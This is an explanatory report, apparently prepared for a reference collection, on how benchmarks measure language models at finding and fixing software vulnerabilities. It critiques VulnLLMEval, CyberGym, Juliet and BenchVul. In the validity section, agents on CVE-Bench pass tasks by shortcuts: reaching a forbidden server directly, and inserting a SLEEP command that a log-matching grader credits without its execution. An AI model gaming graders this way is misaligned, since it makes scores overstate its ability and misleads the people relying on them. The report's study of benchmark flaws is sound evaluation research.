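# Design criteria for benchmarks that test language models on software vulnerability detection and repair

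## What does a benchmark for finding and fixing vulnerabilities consist of?

A vulnerability benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a large language model finds or repairs security flaws in software. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, including source code, and answers written requests with text. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which combine a model with software that lets it open files, run commands and read the output. In both cases, researchers provide code, compare the answer with the one they believe is correct, and publish a score.

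People then use the score to support claims about real software, such as that a model can audit a large codebase or take over patching it. These claims matter in 2026 because the people who process vulnerability reports are falling behind. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reported that submissions to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear the backlog. A model that could do some of this work would be very useful, but relying on one whose score overstates its ability would leave flaws in place that people believe have been dealt with.

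### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker can use to break a security property, usually the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, give a similar definition and advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact.

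MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard list of weakness types, illustrates one common type in MITRE's *CWE-125*, its entry on out-of-bounds reads. Slightly shortened, the example looks like this:

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The function should return the element at position `index`. Its second line is a bounds check, which turns away positions beyond the end of the array but lets negative ones through. The C language does not check array positions by itself, so a call with `index` set to -5 reads memory that lies before the array and returns whatever is there, possibly part of a password or an encryption key. The fix supplies the missing half of the check:

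```c
    if (index >= 0 && index < len) {
```

The vulnerable and safe versions differ by one comparison, which a reader who skims will miss. Whether the first version is a vulnerability at all also depends on code outside the function. If every caller already rejects negative positions, no attacker can reach the bad read. Anyone who asks a model for a verdict on these six lines alone has to determine in some other way whether an attacker can reach it.

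### From discovery to fixing commit

The best-known flaw of this family is Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The encryption protocol has a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends another a short message along with its stated length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message, so a sender who supplied one byte and claimed 60,000 received that byte followed by tens of thousands of bytes of the other machine's memory.

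Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw privately on 1 April 2014. Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller prepared a fix, and Stephen Henson entered it in OpenSSL's code repository. Developers call such a recorded change a commit, and the one that repairs a vulnerability is its fixing commit. This one mainly adds a check that discards a request if its claimed length exceeds the length of the data received. On 7 April the project released the repaired version, 1.0.1g, and announced the flaw as CVE-2014-0160 in an advisory (OpenSSL, 2014).

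A CVE number identifies one publicly reported vulnerability. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the discoverer requests the number from MITRE or another authorised organisation, often the software's vendor. The record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to a public reference. For the type, the CVE Program recommends a CWE number, which identifies a kind of mistake in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration. NIST's analysts may later add their own CWE number, a severity score and a list of affected products, but since April 2026 they have done so routinely only for entries they consider high priority.

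These records need further work before a benchmark builder can use them as test items, each consisting of a known flaw, its type, and the code before and after the repair. The programme's rules recommend listing the fixed versions of a product but do not require a link to the fixing commit, so somebody has to match each flaw to its commit afterwards. The match may not be one to one, because whatever remains open after an incomplete fix may keep the old number or get a new one. Assigning a number also involves judgement, and an organisation that cannot decide, after a good-faith effort, whether something is a vulnerability should assign one anyway.

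### The tasks

Benchmarks in this field draw on five tasks. Three are forms of detection, which means deciding whether code is vulnerable or locating the flaw. The fourth is producing a proof-of-concept (PoC) input, which adds executable evidence for a detection. The fifth is repair, which means writing a patch that removes the vulnerability and preserves the intended behaviour.

| Task | What the model typically receives | What it returns |
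|---|---|---|
| Verdict | One function | "Vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" |
| Weakness type | A function or file | A CWE number |
| Localisation | A whole repository, sometimes with a description of the flaw | A file, function or line |
| PoC | A repository, usually with a description, and a program to run | An input that triggers the vulnerability |
| Patch | Vulnerable code, often with a crash report or PoC | Changed code |

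Verdicts are the easiest answers to score, but also the easiest to get right by luck. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, random guessing scores 50% on average. A model can also be right for a bad reason, for instance by flagging every function that handles network data. Paired evaluation makes both less likely by having the model judge the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code and giving credit only if it gets both right. Random guessing then scores 25% on average, and a model that flags all network code scores zero on pairs that handle network data.

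Vulnerability types are hard to grade because more than one CWE number can fit the same bug. CWE numbers form a hierarchy. The negative index above is a buffer under-read (CWE-127), which is a kind of out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), which is a kind of memory-buffer error (CWE-119). A bug can also involve several weaknesses. MITRE describes Heartbleed as a chain of two, an inconsistent length value that enables an over-read. A grader with a single number in its answer key will mark some defensible answers wrong. Localisation has a similar problem. Heartbleed sat in two functions in different files, and an answer key that listed only one would penalise a model for finding the other.

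For a PoC task, the grader runs the program. An out-of-bounds read often causes no visible failure, so researchers compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program and reports errors like this one. CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks from open-source projects, works this way. In its main setting, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and can try out inputs before submitting one (Ding and Wu, 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*). The grader then performs a differential check by running the submitted input on the vulnerable and fixed versions. The agent passes if only the vulnerable version crashes.

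A repair must remove the flaw and keep the software working, so a benchmark needs to check patches for both. OpenSSL's Heartbleed advisory told users who could not upgrade immediately to recompile the library with heartbeats switched off. That was sound emergency advice, but it removes the feature along with the flaw, and a grader that only reran a PoC would accept it as a repair. In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count an output as a success only if it passes both the functional tests and the security checks. They point out that averaging the two results can hide a complete failure on one of them. Some graders instead compare the model's patch with a reference patch, usually the developers' own fix, although two correct patches can look quite different.

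### The five parts and how each can go wrong

A benchmark for finding or fixing vulnerabilities has five parts: the code, the labels that record the right answers, the prompt and harness through which the model works, the grader, and the metric that turns graded answers into a score. An error in any part affects the score, and the score alone doesn't show which part caused it. Each of the six design criteria that researchers in this field usually cite concerns one or more of these parts.

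The code in a benchmark may be shorter or simpler than real programs, in which case a high score predicts little about how a model will perform on them. The vulnerabilities may also be well known. A model whose training data includes many descriptions of Heartbleed can name the missing check without analysing the code. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

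Wrong labels lower the scores of good models and also push different models' scores together. Suppose a share *e* of the yes/no labels is wrong, and the model's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors. A model with true accuracy *a* then scores

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If one label in five is wrong, a flawless model scores 80%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors. The measured gap is six points instead of ten. Label accuracy, the share of labels that careful review confirms, therefore matters even to someone who only wants to rank models. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a model that has learned the labels' mistakes can outscore a better one.

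The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, feedback and a budget. An agent allowed to test a hundred candidate inputs will usually beat the same model with a single attempt, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. Lin and colleagues list seven things that define an evaluation: the software artifact and task, the context supplied, the model, its tools and permissions, the validators, the budget for computation and retries, and any human help. They treat two scores as directly comparable only if researchers have controlled or analysed the differences in all seven. A model that finds the flaw but gets the required answer format wrong fails the item, so the score can also partly measure formatting.

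A grader can pass wrong answers or fail right ones, and the metric can mislead even when the grader makes no mistakes. If 5% of the functions in a test set are vulnerable, a program that prints "not vulnerable" every time is 95% accurate but finds no vulnerabilities. Small test sets also produce score differences by chance, yet only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

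### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that the benchmark's developers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers use tests to measure traits, such as personality, that they can't observe directly. Bean and colleagues similarly describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Benchmark developers need evidence that the score reflects that phenomenon, but only 53.4% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* observes that, as of 2026, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

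*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity in benchmarks for agents. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that agents receive a positive grade only if they solved the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist breaks both conditions into items that a benchmark's developers can check one by one.

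The "if and only if" means that task validity can fail in two directions. An agent can pass by taking a shortcut. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications with known vulnerabilities, and one of its attacks requires the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed this item suspiciously often. The server was on the same internal network, so agents could reach it directly without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered their success rate by 10%. A capable agent can also fail because the task is impossible or misleading. Ding and Wu compared the materials of every CyberGym task with its crash report, and judged that in 110 tasks the description and the patch both pointed to a different defect from the one that caused the crash. An agent that follows such a description looks for the wrong flaw, and can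 pass only if the fixed version happens to repair that flaw as well.

Outcome validity also fails in both directions. Another CVE-Bench attack uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause, so that the attacker can infer its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so agents could pass by placing the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues report that this inflated performance by 32.5%. CyberGym's differential check is much harder to game, but it does not establish which flaw caused a crash. In one task on HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the target was a flaw in the code that reads one kind of font table. The agent's input instead triggered an unchecked index, a real defect in a different parser, and passed because the fixed version happened to repair that defect too.

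The same check can reject correct answers. If the "fixed" version still contains part of the flaw, an input that triggers the remaining part crashes both versions, and the grader rejects it. Ding and Wu found 205 tasks where this could happen because a defect matching the description survives in the fixed version. A language model did most of their audit by reading the code, while human experts settled disagreements and checked a sample, so the exact counts may change.

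Even if a benchmark's items are sound and its grader never errs, its results can support less than its authors claim. For example, correct verdicts on isolated functions are evidence only about isolated functions. Lin and colleagues tie the scope of a claim to the kind of evidence behind it. A controlled benchmark supports comparisons between systems under its own conditions. Claims that a system works on real projects need whole repositories, executable tests and security checks, and apply only to the projects sampled. Claims that a system is useful in practice need studies that follow real developers over time and count costs and incidents.

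## Where do the six usual criteria come from, and does the benchmark that set them out meet them?

The six criteria come from a comparison table in a paper of September 2024. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2024), in *VulnLLMEval*, introduced a benchmark for finding and repairing vulnerabilities in C code and compared it with five earlier studies on these points:

- Real-world dataset: the code comes from actual software projects.
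- Novel data collection: the researchers gathered the test items in a new way.
- Automated evaluation: a program grades the answers.
- No security experts for labelling: nobody has to read the code to decide which of it is vulnerable.
- Multiple prompt evaluation: the models face more than one prompt.
- Holistic metrics integration: several metrics describe the results.

VulnLLMEval is the only benchmark in the table with full marks on every row, which isn't surprising, since its authors picked the rows to show what was new about it. The ten models it tested date from 2023 and 2024, so we can learn little about current models from its scores. In March 2025, *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025), by the same two authors, presented a larger successor, VulnSage. The VulnLLMEval paper is still worth a close look because it gives enough detail to check each claim in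 the table against the benchmark itself.

### How the pipeline builds a test item

Every item starts from a commit hash, the identifier of one commit. Zibaeirad and Vieira collected the hashes of Linux kernel commits that fix a CVE, along with the matching CVE and CWE numbers, from an earlier dataset, MITRE and the National Vulnerability Database. A script does the rest:

1. It fetches the change and lists the files, the functions, and the added and deleted lines.
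2. For each changed line inside a function, it retrieves the whole function twice, once from the parent commit (the state of the code just before the fix) and once from the fixing commit.
3. For changed lines outside any function, such as a global variable or a macro, it keeps the deleted lines with the old code and the added lines with the new code.
4. It joins the old pieces into one block with the label "vulnerable" and the new pieces into another with the label "patched", and arranges both by file path.

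If the array function from the previous section were in the kernel and someone repaired it, the script would store the version with half a bounds check as vulnerable and the version with the full check as patched. No person reads the code before it is labeled. The labels are correct only if the commit repairs the vulnerability and the patched block contains no others.

The result is 307 pairs of blocks, which cover 285 CVE numbers and 30 types of weakness. The five most common types account for 171 of the pairs, led by memory-buffer errors (CWE-119) with 50. Vulnerable blocks average 202 lines and range from 3 to 3,581. Four of the ten models accept at most 8,192 tokens (short fragments of words or code) at a time, so the longest blocks can't have fit whole.

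### The eight prompts

The prompts' names begin with SVD for software vulnerability detection and SVP for software vulnerability patching.

| Prompt | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SVD1 | Vulnerable block | List the five likeliest CVE numbers |
| SVD2 | Vulnerable block | List the five likeliest CWE numbers |
| SVD3 | Vulnerable block | Decide whether it is vulnerable |
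| SVD4 | Patched block | Decide whether it is vulnerable |
| SVD5 | Vulnerable block, its CVE and CWE numbers | Decide whether it has that vulnerability |
| SVD6 | Patched block, the same numbers | Decide whether it has that vulnerability |
| SVP1 | Vulnerable block | Write a fix |
| SVP2 | Vulnerable block, description from the fixing commit | Write a fix |

The detection prompts left out the commit description, because it sometimes identifies the flaw, but kept the comments in the code. The ten models tested were openly available and came from the CodeLlama, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. All ran at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

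### What the models scored

Top-5 accuracy is the share of blocks for which the right number appears in the model's list of five. For CVE numbers, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 8.14%, or 25 of 307 blocks, and five models never listed the right number. For CWE numbers, the best model was Llama 3 70B, with 22.48%. That is also poor, because a program that ignored the code and always listed the five most common types would score 56%. Strict matching may have lowered the CWE scores somewhat, since the most common answer, CWE-119, is a broad category that contains narrower types.

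On the verdict prompts, the models judged 66.51% of the vulnerable blocks correctly on average, but only 33.19% of the patched ones. When the prompt named the CVE and CWE, the figures were 57.92% and 40.13%. Vulnerable and patched blocks each make up half the test, so overall accuracy was 49.9% without the CVE and CWE and 49.0% with them, about the same as random guessing.

Zibaeirad and Vieira nevertheless report that naming the CVE and CWE improved accuracy by 9% on average. This looks like an error caused by a table whose column headings are in the wrong order. The table gives precision (the share of flagged blocks that are vulnerable), recall (the share of vulnerable blocks that the model flags), accuracy, and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The F1 values match the precision and recall only if the first four columns belong to SVD3 and SVD4 and the last four to SVD5 and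 SVD6. On that reading, the two columns headed "accuracy" hold the precision and recall from SVD5 and SVD6, and the 9% is the difference between them.

With the headings corrected, every model's accuracy is between 47.6% and 52.1%, with or without the hint. Each model gave 614 verdicts per condition. Guessing that many verdicts by coin toss would give an accuracy between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time, so none of the models was detectably better than chance.

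The models did differ in how often they answered "vulnerable". Without the hint, Llama 3 8B flagged 93% of the vulnerable blocks and, as its accuracy implies, 94% of the patched ones. Llama 3 70B flagged 29% and 32%. Any model that rarely flags code will do well on patched blocks, so the larger model's unusually good results on them don't show that it has a better grasp of the difference between vulnerable and patched code, as the paper suggests it may. The paper's broader conclusion, that the models struggle to tell the two versions apart, is well supported and, if anything, understated.

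The models did no better at patching, as far as the metrics can measure. Their fixes were shorter than the developers' and had fewer branches than the original vulnerable code. Some contained placeholders such as "..." in place of the remaining code, and some models returned nothing. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that the models oversimplify and that their patches may need more work before they can be used.

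### Checking the benchmark against its own list

A tick in the comparison table means that a benchmark has a feature, regardless of how well the feature works. VulnLLMEval implements several of its ticked features weakly.

The claim to real-world data is the best supported. The code comes from one of the most widely used programs in the world, and the flaws are ones that its developers repaired. However, the data covers only one project in one language, as the paper acknowledges. The blocks also contain only what the fix changed, so if a function is unsafe because of how an unchanged function calls it, the model is not shown the caller.

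"Novel data collection" here means a new way of gathering the data, not code that the models have not seen. Whether the method is new is debatable. Pereira, Antunes and Vieira (2022), in *A Software Vulnerability Dataset of Large Open Source C/C++ Projects*, had already automated the retrieval of vulnerable and fixed code for 5,214 vulnerabilities in five projects, including the Linux kernel, and VulnLLMEval takes part of its metadata from that dataset. A year earlier, Antunes (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Software Vulnerability Datasets*, a master's thesis that Vieira co-advised, described an automated process for collecting the affected files, functions and classes. VulnLLMEval's main addition is to combine all the changed pieces of a commit into a matched pair of blocks that fit into a prompt.

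The code itself was old and public. The dataset includes CVE-2005-4881 and CVE-2009-2695, and the paper states that many language models train on data that includes the Linux kernel. It puts contamination first among the problems with earlier evaluations and presents its custom dataset as a way to reduce it. But putting public code in a new format does little to reduce contamination, since a model that has read the function and its fix may recognise both.

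SVD1 makes this worse by rewarding memory directly. A CVE identifier consists of a prefix, a year and arbitrary digits, so a model cannot derive it by analysing the code. A model might identify the flaw by reasoning, but it would still have to recall or guess its number. The 25 correct answers from Llama 3.1 70B are therefore better evidence of contamination than of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

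The pipeline could have helped with this, because it is easy to rerun on newer fixes. Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), who built a later evaluation framework called SecureMind, want benchmarks to combine automatic collection with test samples from after a model's training cutoff. VulnSage adds ten vulnerabilities from 2025, which it describes as a very small sample.

The eight prompts are mostly different tasks. SVD3 and SVD4 use the same question for two versions of the code, as do SVD5 and SVD6. Prompts that share a task differ in the information they supply, such as the CVE number or the commit description. The paper calls SVP2 "few-shot", which normally means the prompt includes worked examples, but SVP2 describes the fix and gives no examples. Comparing scores across these prompts therefore doesn't show whether rewording a prompt would change a model's score, and finding that out is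 the main reason to try several prompts.

Results from the successor, VulnSage, suggest that it often would not. Zibaeirad and Vieira wrote four versions of its detection prompt, from a bare yes-or-no question to one that has the model analyse the code and then verify its findings. Average accuracy on vulnerable code rose from 36.7% with the simplest prompt to 57.9% with the most elaborate. Gemma 2 9B rose from 5% to 63% while DeepSeek-V2 fell from 94% to 56%, which reversed their ranking. These figures cover only vulnerable blocks, so they partly reflect how readily a model answers "vulnerable", but a benchmark with a single wording would not have shown these changes.

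The evaluation is automatic, as stated in the table. A script uses text patterns to extract verdicts and numbers from the models' replies. It worked imperfectly for the rankings, because some models described the flaw without giving a number or listed fewer than five, and the script had to flag those replies. Automatic grading is much weaker for patches, because the grader never runs the code. Instead, it uses two metrics to score how closely a patch resembles the developers' fix. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of tokens that the patch and the fix share in order, and CodeBLEU also compares the code's grammatical structure and how data moves between variables. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) points out that such metrics measure how closely a fix matches the reference and not whether it works. Nepal et al. (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*,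 add that CodeBLEU was meant for whole programs or functions, whereas a security fix is typically a small edit.

A third measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through code. Zibaeirad and Vieira treat a modest decrease as a possible sign of cleaner code and a large one as a sign that something is missing. Even a modest decrease is hard to interpret for security fixes, because many of them add a check, and each check adds a path. A model that replaces half the function with a placeholder will also lower the complexity.

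Running the patches would have answered the question more directly, but it would also have shrunk the dataset. *VulnLLMEval* mentions functional testing as future work. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a patch only if the original exploit no longer works against it. It started from more than 400 CVEs and ended up with 23 that had a working exploit and a test that could be automated. *VulnLLMEval* has as many as 307 items partly because its grader doesn't run the patches. Even a check like *VulnRepairEval*'s is too generous, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which found that models improved much faster at suppressing the symptoms a benchmark looks for than at writing patches that pass tests of what the developers intended.

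The benchmark's nine metrics can make a failure look like a success, although using so many sounds holistic. A program that answers "vulnerable" every time would get an F1 score of 67% on the verdict prompts, higher than any of the ten models. Recall can mislead in a similar way. With the CVE and CWE named, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 75% of the vulnerable blocks that held a single function and 87% of those with several functions in one file. The authors infer that the additional functions give the model useful context, but its accuracy was 49% in both cases, so it was just flagging more code, whether vulnerable or not. The dataset consists of pairs, and scoring each pair as a unit would have exposed this, but the authors scored the two halves separately.

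Researchers disagree about whether the remaining criterion, automated labelling, is a strength. Zibaeirad and Vieira argue that labelling by hand is slow, hard to scale and often inconsistent, and that automation reduces bias. They cite *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Le and Babar, 2024). That study does describe manual labelling as costly and incomplete, but its main finding is about errors in automated labels. Le and Babar examined D2A, a dataset whose makers used a program-analysis tool to decide which commits fix vulnerabilities, and found that more than half of its vulnerability labels were wrong.

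VulnLLMEval works differently from D2A, so that error rate does not apply to it. It starts from fixes that people have already reported as fixes, and Le and Babar classify such data as human-labelled because developers or security specialists have vetted it. On this view VulnLLMEval does depend on experts, but they did their work earlier and for another purpose, and the benchmark reuses it without a further check.

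Reusing existing data is reasonable, and probably the only way to get hundreds of items without a lot of work. But fixing commits often contain unrelated changes, and the label "patched" guarantees at most that one particular flaw is gone. In SVD4, a model that calls a patched block vulnerable may have found a different flaw, but the grader will still mark it wrong. SVD6 avoids this problem by naming the vulnerability in question. VulnSage later filtered out about 39% of its initial data as too noisy and used a language model to estimate how much of each remaining commit was unrelated to security. It checked these estimates by manually reviewing a random 2% of the dataset, or about a dozen commits.

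## Should the code be real or synthetic?

Zibaeirad and Vieira's first criterion is that the code should come from actual software projects. Their benchmark meets it but leaves out the unchanged functions that call the vulnerable ones, so a model may lack the information it needs for a correct verdict. Where the code comes from and how much of it the model is given are separate design choices, and both affect what a score means.

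Researchers get vulnerable code in four main ways. They can generate small test programs, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) did for its Juliet suite and the web security non-profit OWASP did for the OWASP Benchmark. They can cut single functions out of real projects, as in the widely used datasets BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They can give the model a whole real repository, as in CyberGym, or write new flaws into one, as the organisers of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) competition did.

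| Kind of code | Who introduced the flaw | Code around the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test program | The benchmark's authors | Complete, but very small |
| Function from a real project | The project's developers, by accident | Missing |
| Whole real repository | The project's developers, by accident | Complete |
| Real repository with a planted flaw | The benchmark's authors | Complete |

### Small generated test programs

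NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, one packaging of the suite, contains 64,099 test cases. They cover 118 types of weakness, according to NIST's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++* (2017). For example, one file from *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy prepared for machine learning, demonstrates a buffer over-read, the kind of flaw behind Heartbleed. In the bad version, a loop reads past the end of a small buffer. The good version uses the same loop with a buffer that is large enough. The file is an example of "flow variant 53", in which the data passes through four functions in four separate files. In another variant, the program calls the second function through a function pointer, which makes the path harder to follow.

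This gives researchers control they rarely have with real code. If a tool finds the over-read when everything is in one function but misses it in variant 53, it probably can't follow data across files. NIST (2025) describes an engineer running a tool on selected programs with known bugs to estimate which kinds of bugs it finds and how often it raises false alarms. People who write synthetic code also know where the flaw is, because they put it there. Newly written code has no published fix that a model could have memorised.

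Juliet has partly lost these advantages. The suite has been public since at least 2012, and Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, consider it likely that both Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are in the training data of current models. Some of Juliet's answers were also wrong. The 2017 version fixed about a dozen systematic problems, which NIST lists as including missing overflows and unintended ones on 64-bit machines. Such errors are at least easy to correct, since fixing a template fixes every case generated from it.

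A more serious problem is that the files reveal the answers. The over-read file is called `CWE126_Buffer_Overread__malloc_char_loop_53c.c`, and a comment at the top says that the bad version uses a small buffer. A model that receives the file as published can name the weakness without looking at the code. Korda and Evron report similar patterns in the OWASP Benchmark. Removing names and comments is simple, but the code still comes from templates, so a model that has learned from some cases may recognise others by their structure.

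Synthetic cases also tend to be easier. Korda and Evron cite earlier research in which detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones. They use these arguments to justify testing their vulnerability-finding tool on live open-source projects instead of a benchmark. That avoids most of the problems above, but nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain, so the results can't show what share the tool missed.

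### Functions cut from real projects

Academic research on machine-learning detectors mostly uses functions from real projects. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024; final version 2025) surveyed 81 papers from leading software-engineering and security venues and found that 88% defined the task as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. Only ten papers worked with whole files, programs, commits or repositories.

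Their opening example shows what can go wrong. CVE-2021-29599 is a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running neural networks on small devices. The vulnerable function divides an array into equal slices. Reduced to its essentials, it does this:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) {
        return ERROR;
    }
    return input_size / num_splits;
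}
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division. For an array of 12 elements, three splits produce slices of four, while five splits leave a remainder of two, so the function returns an error. With zero splits, the check itself crashes the program because computing the remainder requires dividing by zero.

As with MITRE's array example, whether this is a vulnerability depends on the callers. An attacker can crash the program only if a caller takes the number from an outside source, such as a file, and does not reject zero. DiverseVul labels the real function as vulnerable. A model that sees only the function may well give the same label, since missing checks are often vulnerabilities, but it cannot determine whether this one is.

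To measure how common this is, two of the researchers examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They discarded about half as mislabelled, which left 151 real vulnerabilities. They could not confirm any of the 151 from the function alone. In 43–52% of cases, depending on the dataset, they needed information about another function that the code calls, and in 40–47% they needed the value of an argument, as in the TensorFlow example. They also took 90 functions labelled secure and managed to invent a calling context that would make the function vulnerable for 82 of them. Altogether, 97% of the functions in the two samples could not be judged in isolation.

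The result for secure functions is less convincing than the result for vulnerable ones. In one of the paper's examples, a function becomes vulnerable because an invented caller passes it a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. Many C functions would crash if given one, so a determined reviewer can nearly always invent a context that makes a function vulnerable, however unlikely that context is in practice. The result for vulnerable functions is stronger, but it applies a strict standard. A human auditor would often be satisfied with a tool that says "check the callers of this function". A benchmark with yes/no labels can't give credit for that answer. Risse and colleagues mention letting models abstain as one possible remedy, but add that models could then detect very few vulnerabilities, because so few are visible in the function itself.

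### High scores from word counts

If the functions lack the necessary information, detectors' high scores on them need another explanation. Risse and colleagues suspected that the datasets contain clues unrelated to security. They trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurs in a function, ignoring word order and code structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset and metric | Leading detector | Word counts only |
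|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The BigVul result is the most striking. Only 4.5% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 0.09. The F1 score on Devign means much less, because almost half of its functions are labelled vulnerable. Flagging all of them would score about 0.65, which is higher than the word-count classifier's score. Accuracy is a fairer comparison on Devign. Always answering "not vulnerable" would be right 52% of the time, and the word-count classifier closes about 70% of the gap between that and the leading detector. The classifier failed on DiverseVul, so word counts in that dataset may contain fewer clues to the labels.

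The experiment shows that a detector could get a high score on BigVul without understanding the code. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the leading detectors work this way. The concern also applies mainly to detectors trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. A general-purpose language model that is only prompted won't have learned a dataset's quirks unless the dataset was in its training data. However, it still isn't shown the code that calls the function it is judging.

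### BenchVul

A detector that relies on a dataset's quirks should do badly on data from elsewhere. To check this, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built a test set called BenchVul in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They merged seven public datasets of vulnerable functions and their fixes, then removed duplicates. They reduced MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses to 21 types and looked for 50 pairs of each, accepting a pair only if a reader could understand the flaw from the function alone.

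Real code yielded only 190 such pairs. Of these, 149 involved SQL injection, command injection or cross-site scripting, in which a program inserts a user's input into a database query, a system command or a web page without making it safe. Fourteen of the 21 types had no real examples.

This helps explain why Risse and colleagues found no self-contained vulnerabilities in their sample, which was mostly C code with many memory errors. In an injection flaw, the input and the dangerous operation often sit in the same function, whereas a buffer's size is often set outside the function that uses it. BenchVul has no real example of an out-of-bounds read, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Single functions may be an acceptable unit for some web flaws, but they are a poor one for memory errors.

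Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the remaining 860 pairs, working in four roles. The first role invented an application and a way to attack it, the second wrote the vulnerable code, the third repaired it, and the fourth compared the two versions. GPT-4o checked the results, and a person reviewed every pair. Seven other researchers then examined 275 pairs from the whole benchmark and judged 92% of them correct.

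Li and colleagues trained several models on each of eight datasets. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for six of the datasets. TitanVul is the researchers' own cleaned-up training set. Random guessing scores 0.5 in every column.

| Training data | Held-out part of the same data | BenchVul, real | BenchVul, synthesised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.703 | 0.493 | 0.524 |
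| CVEfixes | 0.518 | 0.837 | 0.702 |
| CleanVul | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.754 |
| DiverseVul | 0.538 | 0.654 | 0.720 |
| PrimeVul | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.703 |
| TitanVul | 0.590 | 0.881 | 0.785 |

The model trained on BigVul got the best score on its own data but did no better than guessing on BenchVul. The problem is in BigVul itself, and testing on a held-out part of BigVul would not have revealed it. BigVul consists mostly of memory errors in C and C++, and the real part of BenchVul mostly of injection flaws, but this difference doesn't explain the result. When Li and colleagues tested the models on only BenchVul's C and C++ samples, the BigVul model still scored just 0.517, while models trained on DiverseVul and PrimeVul, which are also mostly C and C++, scored 0.763 and 0.740.

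In the last two columns, neither real nor synthesised code is consistently easier. The synthesised part was harder for the models trained on CVEfixes and TitanVul and easier for those trained on DiverseVul and PrimeVul. GPT-4.1, which is no longer a current model, scored about the same on both when given only a plain question, with 0.623 on the real samples and 0.597 on the synthesised ones.

However, the two parts contain almost entirely different kinds of flaws. The researchers synthesised code only where real examples ran out, so all 50 SQL injection pairs are real and all the out-of-bounds reads are synthetic. CVEfixes has a lot of SQL injection and PrimeVul has a lot of memory errors, which is probably why CVEfixes does better on the real part and PrimeVul on the synthetic part. To learn how the origin of the code affects scores, researchers would need real and synthetic examples of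 the same flaws.

A further experiment gives somewhat better evidence that synthetic code resembles real code in useful ways. When Li and colleagues added 100 synthesised pairs per weakness type to TitanVul, the accuracy of the model trained on it rose from 0.881 to 0.932 on BenchVul's real samples and from 0.785 to 0.888 on the synthesised ones. Some of the larger gain on the synthesised samples may come from familiarity with the generator's style, because the same pipeline produced both the extra training data and those test items.

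### Which safe code to include

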